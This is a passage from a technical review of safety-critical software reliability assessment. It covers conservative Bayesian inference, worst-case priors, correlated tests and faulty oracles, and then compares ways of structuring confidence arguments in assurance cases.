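- The band that contains the upper value has its probability exactly there, unless it also contains the lower value. The band that contains the lower value may need a separate check to see which placement gives the worse answer.

Salako and Muhammad describe the upper value as attracting probability and the lower one as repelling it. Both values depend on the answer, so an analyst has to find all three together by repeated approximation.

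The lowest band's probability is always placed at a pfd of zero, so any failure eliminates that band. If an assessor states only two bands, one failure leaves all the belief in the upper band, which extends to a pfd of 1, and the worst-case chance of future success is then zero. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor needs at least three bands, or at least three in addition to a probability of perfection.

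### The formula without failures

If there have been no failures, the lower value disappears. Call the upper value z. Bands below z have their probability at their top end, bands above z have it at their bottom end, and the band containing z has it at z. If wᵢ is the probability of band i and pᵢ is its point, the lowest chance of m more successes is

S = Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁺ᵐ / Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

and z must satisfy

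S = (1 − z)ᵐ × (n + m)/n

Take an assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, and a system that has just passed 1,000 demands. To find the chance that it will pass the next 1,000, put 90% of the probability at 10⁻⁴ and 10% at z. Solving the two equations gives z ≈ 0.00082, and then

S ≈ (0.9 × 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.99918²⁰⁰⁰) / (0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.99918¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.88

A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ would have a 90.5% chance of passing the next 1,000 demands. The assessor's doubt therefore lowers this chance by only about 2.4 percentage points. To get a much better guarantee, the assessor would need a stronger belief about the good systems, such as a probability of perfection.

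### How many demands a prediction requires

Salako and Muhammad's comparison of CBI with a uniform prior, described earlier for a failure-free record, uses Littlewood and Wright's requirement for the next 46 demands. It also covers records with failures. The totals, including any failed demands, are:

| Failures | Full uniform prior | CBI with three bands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
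| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 4 | 23,107 | 123,607 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Once there are failures, CBI needs five to six times as many demands as the uniform prior, and the gap does not close as failures accumulate. The additional data do not outweigh the prior because the system must keep meeting the same strict requirement and the three bands constrain the prior only loosely at the pfds that matter.

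Some choices of bands make the requirement impossible to meet after one failure, regardless of how many successes follow. After a failure, the worst-case chance of m successes cannot exceed (1 − y₂)ᵐ, where y₂ is the top of the second band. In this example, that limit falls below the required 99% if y₂ is greater than about 0.00022. An assessor should check this limit before testing starts, because changing the bands after seeing a failure would defeat the purpose of stating them in advance.

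### A shortcut that is safe but loose

An engineer might use the worst-case expected pfd, y*, from the earlier method instead of the new theorem. If y* is a cautious value for one demand, then (1 − y*)ᵐ seems to be a cautious estimate of the probability of surviving m demands. In the example with 1,000 successes, y* is about 0.000139, and this shortcut gives 0.87, compared with 0.88 from the theorem.

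Bishop and colleagues called this calculation "incorrect" and said that the assessor must find the worst prior for survival itself. The calculation does not give the exact worst case, as they said, but Jensen's inequality shows that its error is always in the safe direction.

To see why, suppose a system is equally likely to have a pfd of 0 or 0.002. Its chance of surviving 1,000 demands is the average of 100% and 13.5%, or about 57%. Using the average pfd of 0.001 gives only 37%, because it ignores the possibility that the system is perfect. The curve (1 − p)ᵐ bends upwards in the same way for every m above 1, so averaging the survival chances always gives at least as much as using the average pfd. For every prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, therefore,

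chance of m successes ≥ (1 − expected pfd)ᵐ ≥ (1 − y*)ᵐ

where the expected pfd is the one after the tests. For a single future demand the shortcut is exact.

The shortcut becomes much too pessimistic over long periods. In the same example, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands is 34%, and the shortcut gives 25%. The difference is much greater for an assessor whose only belief is that the system has a 90% chance of being perfect. After 1,000 successes, y* is about 0.000039, so the shortcut gives only a 2% chance of surviving 100,000 demands. The true worst case is above 90%, since a perfect system never fails. The shortcut is useful as a quick check, but relying on it for a whole operating life could lead a regulator to reject a system that the evidence supports.

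### The worst prior depends on the claim

The number y* is safe to reuse in this way, but the earlier warning against reusing a worst prior also applies to predictions. For the assessor with 90% confidence in 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 successes, the prior that is worst for the expected pfd gives a 35.4% chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands, but the actual worst case is 34.1%.

This assessor needs a different prior for each claim:

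| Claim | Where the worst prior puts the 10% doubt | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pfd | 0.00114 | 0.000139 |
| Confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ | Just above 0.001 | 95.7% |
| Next 1,000 demands succeed | 0.00082 | 88.1% |
| Next 10,000 demands succeed | 0.00035 | 34.1% |

For a longer prediction, the doubt moves to a lower pfd. A system with a pfd of 0.00035 would probably have passed the first 1,000 demands, so the tests do little to rule it out, yet it has only about a 3% chance of surviving the next 10,000. A system with a higher pfd would be even less likely to survive the next 10,000, but the tests would have given the assessor more reason to rule it out.

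The most conservative prior depends on the operating record as well as on the claim. In the vehicle study, this prior puts the company's 90% belief at the safety target while there are no fatalities, but after the first fatality that belief can move down to ℓ. Keeping the earlier prior after the accident could therefore give too favourable an answer.

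## Checking the assumptions behind the test statistics

CBI searches for the worst prior that fits an assessor's beliefs, but it combines every prior with the same likelihood, pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ. That formula describes repeated draws from one unchanging urn. If the tests did not work like that, the reported worst case may be better than the truth. Bishop and colleagues therefore attach conditions to the result that 4,602 successes give 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³, including a perfect oracle and test demands that represent real use. In all, an assessor has five assumptions to check:

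| Assumption | How it can fail | Where the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Test demands match the operational profile | The generator never produces one kind of emergency | A comparison of the test demands with plant records and the hazard analysis |
| The oracle misses no failure | The oracle's designer misread the specification | Deliberately wrong responses that the oracle accepts |
| Results are independent, with a constant failure probability | One demand leaves the software in a state that affects the next | Failures that come in runs, or that are more common in some batches |
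| The system has not changed | An engineer edits a setting halfway through the tests | Records of versions and settings |
| The assessor fixed the prior before seeing the results | A good run of tests persuades the assessor to state a stronger belief | The date on the written belief |

Most of these checks need evidence from outside the test results, because a record without failures looks the same whether the system is excellent or the oracle accepts every output.

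### Demands, oracle, version and prior

Suppose one kind of emergency makes up 0.1% of real demands and the test generator never produces it. The software could mishandle every such emergency and still pass every test, so no number of successes would rule out a pfd of 10⁻³.

The effect of a poor oracle depends on which failures it misses. If it overlooks half of all failures at random, testers need about twice as many successes to support the same bound. If it always accepts one kind of wrong response, more tests reveal nothing about that kind of failure. Testers can check the oracle by giving it wrong responses, but only of the kinds they have thought of.

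Updates and changes of environment can alter the failure probability. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* restricts its results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment.

The prior must describe what the assessor knew before testing, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) insist in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*. Adjusting the prior after seeing the test results counts the tests twice. In the earlier reactor example, an assessor who began with 50% confidence in 10⁻⁴ but restated that prior confidence as 90% after 2,663 successes would report 99% confidence in 10⁻³ instead of about 92%.

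### A model of correlated results

Software failures may cluster for several reasons. A failure can corrupt the program's internal state, so that it also mishandles the next demand. The inputs to a control program usually change gradually, so once they enter a region that the program mishandles, they may stay there for a while. Successes can cluster too, for example when testers happen to run a long series of easy demands.

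Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the pfd p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. To keep the pfd at p on every demand, the chance of a failure just after a success must be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The chance of n successes in a row is then

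(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, the last result makes no difference to the next one, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is higher than p, the results are positively correlated, so failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes. If λ is lower than p, the results are negatively correlated and tend to alternate.

Positive correlation makes it much easier for a bad system to pass. For a system with a pfd of 10⁻³, the formula gives these chances of passing 4,602 tests:

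| λ | Average length of a run of failures | Chance of passing all 4,602 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 63% |
| 1 | Endless | 99.9% |

When λ is 1, every demand has the same result as the first, so 4,602 demands provide no more evidence than one. When λ is lower, testers can compensate by running more tests. If failures come in runs of two on average, for example, testers need about twice as many demands. But nobody knows λ, and testers can't estimate it from a record without failures, because the record contains no runs of failures.

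### How doubt about independence caps confidence

Salako and Zhao treat λ as another unknown about which the assessor has beliefs. The assessor states a probability, here called c, that the results are positively correlated, and another that they are negatively correlated. The remaining probability is the assessor's confidence that the results are independent. The calculation then finds the worst joint prior for the pfd and λ.

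In their nuclear example, an assessor is 70% confident that a protection system has no faults and wants to claim a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. With α as the probability of perfection and b as the bound, the worst prior divides the assessor's belief among three possibilities:

- The system is perfect, with probability α, and passes every test.
- The system has a pfd just above b and its results are independent. This has probability 1 − α − c, and such a system passes all n tests with probability (1 − b)ⁿ.
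- The system has a pfd just above b and its results are perfectly correlated. This has probability c, and such a system passes with probability 1 − b, however many tests there are.

Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence in the bound:

P(pfd ≤ b | n successes) ≥ α / [α + (1 − α − c)(1 − b)ⁿ + c(1 − b)]

The probability of negative correlation has almost no effect, because a long run of successes is itself evidence against it. The value of c matters a great deal:

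| Successes | c = 0 | c = 0.1% | c = 1% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 86.4% | 86.3% | 85.7% | 83.1% |
| 37,500 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 92.6% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 93.3% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 93.3% |

As n grows, the middle term in the denominator disappears and the last term stays. With c at 1%, confidence can therefore never exceed

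0.7 / (0.7 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 98.6%

The assessor's doubt rises from 1% to 1.4% after the tests. The tests rule out imperfect systems with independent results, which had 29% of the probability, so the probabilities of the two remaining explanations rise in proportion. An assessor who subtracted the original 1% doubt from 100% would be slightly too optimistic.

The same cap applies to any flaw that would let a bad system pass every test, such as an oracle that never reports a failure. Here c is the probability that the flaw exists and the system is worse than b. If c is 30% in this example, every imperfect system could pass, and confidence stays at about 70% however long testing continues.

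### Why successes can lower confidence

More successes can reduce confidence when the assessor believes the system is very good but gives no probability to its being perfect. This never happens in the nuclear example.

In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim 10⁻⁴. If c is 1%, their formula gives:

| Successes | Worst-case confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
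|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At first, successful tests mainly rule out mediocre systems with independent results, so confidence rises. Later, the record becomes unlikely even for the system the assessor hoped for. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has less than a 1% chance of handling 500,000 independent demands without failing, whereas a system just worse than 10⁻⁴ with perfectly correlated results has a 99.99% chance. The successes therefore favour the explanation that something is wrong with the tests.

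A perfect system is certain to pass any number of tests, so no run of passes is too long to be explained by perfection. The belief in perfection therefore prevents the decline, and confidence in the bound approaches the cap and stays near it.

The decline occurs even when assessors fully specify their beliefs about the pfd. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, gave three imaginary assessors complete Beta priors for the pfd, with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence in 10⁻⁴. Each also had 5% doubt about positive correlation and 5% about negative correlation. At first, their worst-case confidence almost matched the ordinary Bayesian answer. It then grew more slowly, reached a peak and fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that this happens for any c above zero, because a Beta prior gives no probability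 to a pfd of exactly zero.

The extreme case of λ = 1 seems implausible for most software, because it means that a system that fails once will fail on every later demand. A single failure followed by a success would rule it out. Salako and Zhao accordingly found that a few failures can allow confidence to approach certainty, but only after a very large number of further successes. If prior confidence in positive correlation is too high, confidence does not approach certainty even then.

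It is better to find evidence that limits λ before testing. In the example above, confidence would keep rising if the assessor could show that runs of failures average fewer than ten, because a system just worse than 10⁻⁴ would then be less likely to pass a long test than one with a pfd of 10⁻⁵. Resetting the software and its simulated plant between demands would support such a limit, but it would not help with an oracle that misses the same failure every time.

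### A faulty oracle as a rival explanation

Littlewood and Wright (2007) had already found a similar decline when they modelled doubt about the oracle directly in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They assumed that test results were independent and that a faulty oracle would pass every test.

In their example, the assessor begins with 99.6% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³. After 17,921 tests without a failure, confidence falls to 66.8%. Over the same tests, the probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%.

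The assessor is nearly certain that the specification is correct and, in that case, expects a pfd of about 0.0004. An imperfect system of that quality would have only about one chance in 400 of passing all the tests with a sound oracle, so a faulty oracle explains the successes much better. The assessor also believes that an incorrect specification would probably mean both a faulty oracle and a system that fails on about a third of demands. The successes raise the probability of that combination from 0.4% to 33%.

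Littlewood and Wright found these values by a computer search for surprising cases, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. But the example shows why assessors should not treat doubts about the tests and doubts about the system as separate without a reason. If one misreading of the specification can mislead both the programmers and the oracle's designer, the oracle is most likely to fail when the program is wrong.

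A fall in confidence can also come from a bad simplification in the model. Littlewood and colleagues considered a two-channel system and assumed that the channels' pfds were known to be exactly 0.001 and 0.0005. After 10,000 demands on which neither channel failed, the median estimate of the system's pfd rose from 0.00025 to 0.00042. With the channel pfds fixed, failure-free demands are most common when the channels' failures coincide, so the clean record seemed to be evidence that they do. A more sensible conclusion is that the channels are better than assumed. Littlewood and colleagues called the result "clearly wrong" and blamed the simplification.

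### Asking experts for small probabilities

The nuclear example requires an assessor to judge c very precisely. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 37,500 successes if c is zero, 50,000 if it is 0.5% and 83,000 if it is 0.7%. If c is 0.71%, no number of successes is enough.

Few people could say which of these values describes their belief. Historical records would help only if there were many of them. By the rule used earlier for perfect products, supporting a 0.7% doubt would take about 140 past test programmes, all known to have been sound.

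Formal elicitation methods give experts a structured way to turn their judgement into probabilities. For example, an analyst may describe several possible failures and ask how surprised the expert would be to see each one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites NUREG-1150, a US study of nuclear risk, which used formal elicitation for quantities that lacked enough data. These methods are meant to make judgements transparent, repeatable and less biased. They cannot recover a correct prior probability, because none exists independently of what the expert knows.

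An assessor can also replace one tiny probability with two larger ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the oracle overlooks some kind of failure and, if it does, a 10% chance that the system fails in that way often enough to break the bound. Multiplying these gives a c of 0.5%. The expert must estimate the second probability assuming that the oracle is faulty, since the same misunderstanding may have affected the software.

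Salako and Zhao still regard elicitation as an open problem and recommend repeating the calculation with different values to see which beliefs deserve the most effort. In their examples, assessors can be vague about negative correlation but not about positive correlation. For a system that cannot be perfect, 100,000 successes support a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence if c is zero, but the bound is at least 0.1 if c is only 0.35%. When an assessor cannot choose between two plausible priors, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the only practical solution may be to use the more pessimistic one.

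### Which assumptions CBI protects against

CBI protects an assessor from errors in the unstated parts of the prior, but its guarantee holds only for the evidence and likelihood used in the calculation. For example, Salako and Muhammad's theorem about surviving future demands models failures as a Bernoulli process, so its worst case assumes independent results. Doubts about the oracle, the operational profile or changes to the system have no effect on the answer unless the analyst adds them to the model.

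Leaving out details of the evidence can also make CBI too optimistic, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* demonstrates with a safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. The assessor is 90% confident that its total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, it fails once. To regain 95% confidence in the bound it had supported before the failure, the monitor needs the following number of further successes:

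| What the assessor uses | Further successes needed |
|---|---|
| Only the fact that one failure occurred | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type of failure, and a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type | About 10¹³ |
| The type of failure, and a minimum only for the total | No number is enough |

In the last row, the stated beliefs allow for the possibility that no good monitor can produce the type of failure that occurred. In that case, one such failure removes all belief that the monitor is good. An assessor who knows only the number of failures, and not their type, cannot detect this problem. If the log does not record the type, the assessor can calculate the confidence for each possible type and report the lowest.

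Salako and Zhao recommend a similar check for any doubtful assumption. The analyst replaces the model with a slightly more general one that includes the original as a special case, then sees whether the conclusion changes. The Klotz model relaxes independence in this way, but it assumes that each result depends only on the one before it and that the strength of the correlation never changes. It therefore cannot represent a software update that introduces a fault, or a season in which difficult demands become more common.

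## Writing a separate confidence argument

The calculation that capped confidence at 98.6% used a probability, c, that the system is bad and a flaw in the tests hides it. The assessor cannot estimate c from the test results. The estimate has to rest on other reasons, such as who designed the oracle and how the testers chose the demands, and the assessor has to set these out so that other people can check them. There may be no statistics to support claims such as "the hazard analysis missed nothing".

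Engineers usually mix such reasons into the safety argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed putting them in a separate confidence argument.

### Two arguments and the links between them

In this proposal, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard, for example "The software trips the reactor when coolant flow falls below the limit." The claim "An independent team reviewed the hazard analysis" belongs in the confidence argument, because the review is a reason to trust the analysis and does not itself control a hazard.

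Hawkins and colleagues wanted the division because engineers tended to include anything that might bear on safety "just in case". The resulting arguments were long and rambling, so reviewers could overlook a missing step.

The two arguments meet at assurance claim points. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the University of York's way of drawing safety arguments, boxes hold the claims and evidence, and arrows connect them. A small black square on an arrow marks a claim point, where the confidence argument has to justify the connection. There are three kinds:

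| Connection | What the author asserts | Example from the reactor case |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The subclaims, if true, are enough to establish the claim | A complete specification and a faithful program make dangerous failures rare |
| Context | The background information is correct and suits this system | The list of plant conditions that require a trip |
| Evidence | The evidence is trustworthy and supports this claim | The log of 5,000 simulated emergencies |

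### Finding, reducing and accepting assurance deficits

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in one of these assertions. It does not mean that anything is wrong. Suppose a program must always return a value, and nobody has analysed it for endless loops. The program may have no such loops, but the engineer should ask how likely the analysis would be to find one. A list of deficits shows where to look for evidence against the safety claim.

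Hawkins and colleagues' procedure for each claim point has three steps:

1. Find the deficits by asking how the assertion could be false. For test evidence, they suggest poorly defined test cases, incomplete coverage, a faulty oracle, testers who did not follow the procedure, the wrong version of the system and corrupted results.
2. Reduce each deficit by changing the system, its operation, the safety argument or the supporting evidence.
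3. Accept what remains if further work would cost too much for the risk involved. The author argues that evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, that the safety argument would barely suffer if it did, or both.

The third step resembles the earlier suggestion that operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable". It still relies on expert judgement because the procedure sets no numerical limit on the remaining doubt.

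### A confidence argument for a test record

Suppose the safety argument claims that the protection system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, and cites the log of 5,000 failure-free trials. For an item of evidence, Hawkins and colleagues argue separately that it is trustworthy and that it is appropriate for the claim. An illustrative confidence argument could read as follows:

- The log is trustworthy.
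  - An independent team followed a written procedure and kept the raw recordings.
  - The testers might have run an old version of the software. However, the equipment recorded a digital fingerprint of the program before every batch, and each one matches the version that will go into the plant.
  - The oracle might accept a wrong response. It rejected all 300 wrong responses that engineers planted, and its designers worked from the physics of the plant instead of the software specification. They are therefore less likely to have shared the programmers' mistakes.
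- The log is appropriate for the claim.
  - A failure-free run of this length supports 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, if the demands are independent and match real use.
  - One demand might affect the next, so the testers reset the software and the simulated plant each time.
  - The simulator might leave out some emergencies. A comparison with plant records shows that it never combines a slow loss of coolant flow with a faulty sensor, which happens in about 0.1% of real demands.

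The last deficit is too serious to accept, because failures in those emergencies alone could make the claim false. The engineers could add the combination to the simulator and run more tests. They could also make the hardware system respond to it, forbid operation with a faulty sensor, or add a separate proof that the software handles it.

Hawkins and colleagues do not turn such reasons into numbers. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) could cite the points about the oracle to defend a low value of c, but the 300 planted errors do not determine whether c should be 0.5% or 1%.

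The author also has to consider the confidence argument as a whole. A weakness in one part may matter little because other evidence makes up for it. But two lines of evidence may share a weakness, as when code reviewers and testers rely on the same faulty specification. In a large case, it may be impractical to write an argument for every claim point, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend starting with the points that matter most for reducing risk.

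### Counting the doubts that remain

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) kept the separate confidence argument but built it entirely from defeaters and the evidence that eliminates them. This approach developed into eliminative argumentation, which follows Francis Bacon's principle that confidence in a claim grows as people find reasons to doubt it and show that those reasons are false.

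Suppose the claim is that the system trips the reactor whenever coolant flow is lost, and the evidence is that it did so in every simulation. The method looks for three kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, the system may fail to trip when one pump is out of service.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. For example, the testers may have run the wrong version.
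- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The simulator may produce only sudden losses of flow, in which case the results are correct but the claim does not follow from them.

If the author has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, the "Baconian probability" of the claim is i/n, which Goodenough and colleagues read as "i out of n". In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error that makes the block fail every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks.

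| Kind of defeater | What could be wrong | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Any of the four blocks contains such an error | 3 of 4 |
| Undercutting | Running every block successfully does not rule out such errors | 1 of 1 |
| Undermining | The oracle is wrong, the version is wrong, or the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | 4 of 8 |

The score of 4/8 does not mean the claim has a 50% chance of being true. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of such an error, the ordinary probability of the claim is 99.6% before the test and 99.9% after it. Goodenough and colleagues think the score gives more insight than these probabilities into what the test achieved.

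The main objection to counting defeaters is that it gives a far-fetched doubt the same weight as a likely one. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left it for later work. The score also depends on how the author divides up the claim. The example program has only two paths, so an author who argued over paths would have eliminated one of two rebutting defeaters instead of three of four, using the same test and leaving the same code untested. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores between arguments.

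The score can also discourage reviewers from searching thoroughly for doubts. A reviewer who thinks of a ninth doubt lowers the score from 4/8 to 4/9, although the reviewer now knows more about the system. And once 15,000 successful tests have eliminated a defeater, another 15,000 add nothing to the score, whereas under CBI they would usually support a tighter bound. A regulator would learn more from a list of the four remaining doubts than from the score.

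Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) report in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that specialists also disagree about whether eliminating a defeater should increase confidence. Some think it only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt, while others think that finding and answering the doubt should add to that confidence. In Bayesian terms, the answer depends on what the assessor believed at the start. An assessor whose 95% confidence already allowed for a faulty oracle should become more confident after ruling one out. An assessor who had never considered that the oracle might be faulty was overconfident, and ruling out the fault only justifies the confidence they already had.

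### Keeping the doubts inside one argument

Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, puts the conditions and doubts in the main argument. Every reasoning step has to be deductive, so that if its subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. A side-claim states whatever conditions this requires:

(side-claim and all subclaims) → claim

For example, an author may support "the design controls every hazard" with one subclaim for each hazard on a list. The step is valid only if the list is complete and the engineers considered the hazards in combination as well as individually. That condition becomes the side-claim, which needs its own support. Hawkins and colleagues would have justified the list in the confidence argument.

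Bloomfield and Rushby insist on deductive steps because they think any weaker step has a gap that could hide a safety flaw. Turning a condition into a side-claim lets reviewers see exactly what the conclusion depends on, but it does not make the condition more certain. For example, nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete.

The method introduces evidence in two steps. The author first makes a claim about a measurement, such as "the oracle reported no failures in 5,000 simulated demands", and then connects it to a useful claim, such as "the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³". The conditions about the oracle, the simulator and independence belong to the second step.

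Bloomfield and Rushby show why this matters with an example from the Second World War. American analysts found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of returning aircraft and 1.11 in the engines. The data came only from aircraft that had survived, so the correct measured claim was that aircraft could survive heavy damage to the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where there were no holes, instead of adding it to the fuselage as the data had seemed to suggest.

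Anyone who doubts a claim or a step can attach a defeater to it. The developers then have to refute the defeater or correct the argument. They can stop when the argument is "indefeasible", meaning that they have considered every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

Doubts that nobody can remove stay in the case as residual doubts. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that can tolerate two faults, although a third might occur. The evaluators have to consider how likely a third fault is and how much harm it would do, then record whether they accept the risk. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a case has failed to establish its main claim if it contains a significant doubt that nobody can reduce.

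An argument is sound when it has no missing parts, reviewers accept the justification for every step, and the evidence has enough weight. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability for the main claim only after the argument is sound, so a high probability cannot make up for a missing step. The next section covers the rules for this calculation.

### Measuring the weight of evidence

An assessor may be confident in a claim for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which compare confidence before and after the evidence. One comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

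Keynes measure = log [P(claim given evidence) / P(claim)]

Another, from the statistician I. J. Good, dates from wartime codebreaking and uses odds:

log-odds measure = log [odds of claim given evidence / odds of claim]

Both are zero if the evidence makes no difference. Assessors who dislike giving exact probabilities can choose from a verbal scale, on which "neutral" counts as 0.5, "confident" as 0.9 and "very confident" as 0.99. Moving from neutral to confident gives a Keynes measure of log₁₀(0.9/0.5), or 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm" and would check it with another measure.

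| Effect of the evidence | Keynes measure | Log-odds measure |
|---|---|---|
| From neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9) | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| From confident (0.9) to very confident (0.99) | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The two measures rank these cases in opposite orders. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this can happen but expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. Even then, the measures can disagree if the assessor is already confident, because a claim that starts at 0.9 can never have a Keynes measure above 0.05. The log-odds measure seems better suited to safety cases, where assessors often have to raise confidence that is already high. It also matches the earlier calculation, in which 2,663 successful tests multiplied the odds by eleven, since log 11 is 1.04.

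The log-odds measure has an equivalent form that compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. This makes the assessor consider how an unsafe system might have produced the same evidence. It also shows why a new kind of evidence can add more support than extra tests. After thousands of successful tests, another success is likely whether or not the claim is true, but a clean result from static analysis may be much less likely if the claim is false.

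Evidence can score highly for a claim while supporting only part of it. Drawing an ace from a pack of cards raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, a Keynes measure of 1.11, but the probability that the card is red remains 1/2. Similarly, good test results might strongly support the claim "the program is correct and the specification is complete" without providing evidence about the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require support for each part separately.

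They do not specify how high a score has to be, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that practitioners must set their own thresholds.

### How confidence arguments go wrong

One problem is ambiguous context. The GSN standard allowed authors to use context to clarify a claim but not to support it. In Hawkins and colleagues' method, however, citing a hazard list as context also asserts that the list is complete and correct. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, imagines two people reviewing different parts of a case. The first thinks the list only explains the word "hazard" and sees nothing to check. The second assumes that somebody has already confirmed that it is complete. The system could then enter service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed.

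Graydon, who had co-written the original proposal, recommended using context only to define terms. The completeness of the hazard list would become an ordinary claim in the safety argument, with its own evidence. Definitions need care too. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of an insulin pump, the safety argument separates doses the patient commanded from doses the patient did not command. If the pump accepts commands over Bluetooth, the definition has to make clear which group includes a dose an attacker requested.

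Confidence arguments can also go on forever, because each reason for trusting the evidence needs evidence of its own. In the reactor example, somebody could ask who checked the 300 planted errors. Hawkins and colleagues stop when no reasonable observer would deny that an item offers positive support. This is a weak test, since an item can offer some support without offering enough. Assurance 2.0 has a stricter rule, which is to stop when no remaining doubt could change the decision. However, developers who want approval may decide too soon that they have reached that point.

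Authors may also fill in a standard pattern without thinking about the system. Part of the insulin pump's confidence argument cites a lack of reported problems with the word processor as evidence that it probably did not corrupt the design document. Almost any project could include the same paragraph. Graydon also sees no reason to write a confidence argument for one step, where it would only state that somebody had made an obvious check.

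In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) identifies three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, assurance work that starts only after the design is complete, and safety cases that are mere paperwork. Hawkins expects a better process to help more than new notations and tools. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, notes that outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias but usually arrive late. It suggests that developers also build a "countercase", which argues that the main claim is false.

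In a study by Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, a reviewer deliberately looked for doubts about a draft safety case for an infusion pump and recorded the 127 that seemed credible. The safety case had over 600 elements and 96 claims. About half of the doubts concerned the reasoning, 44% the evidence or subclaims, and 6% the context. The reviewer began with a list of five types of defeater but soon found it more efficient to read without it.

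The case was an incomplete research example, so a finished one might contain far fewer problems. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński addressed a sample of the doubts and resolved some by correcting the safety argument itself. Writing only a confidence argument around the original reasoning would have left those errors in place.

### One argument or two

Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument is most useful when the reader wants to see how the system controls its hazards, because explanations of version control and test procedures in the same diagram would make that harder to follow. Hawkins and colleagues reported that separation made their arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but they described this experience as preliminary.

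Separation also lets readers go through the safety argument without noticing the doubts about it. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried to avoid this by giving each reasoning step a "rationale" that holds its own small confidence argument. Their software can display the safety argument, the confidence argument or both. Bloomfield and Rushby's software can hide refuted defeaters, and their method keeps the argument short by referring to technical theories that experts have documented elsewhere. With such tools, the size of a combined argument is a weaker reason to split it in two.

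Graydon's example suggests a way to divide the material between the two arguments. If the conclusion follows only under a condition, such as a complete hazard list, that condition belongs in the main argument, where every reviewer will see it. The reasons for trusting a test log or a tool can go in a separate argument, as long as a marked link shows which claim would be weaker if those reasons were wrong.

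### What practitioners use

Both approaches have some official support. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński report that the US Food and Drug Administration recommended a separate confidence argument in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps. Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) added claim points and a way to show challenges to an argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends claim points to safety during operation, with operational arguments that are separate from the design-time argument but linked to it.

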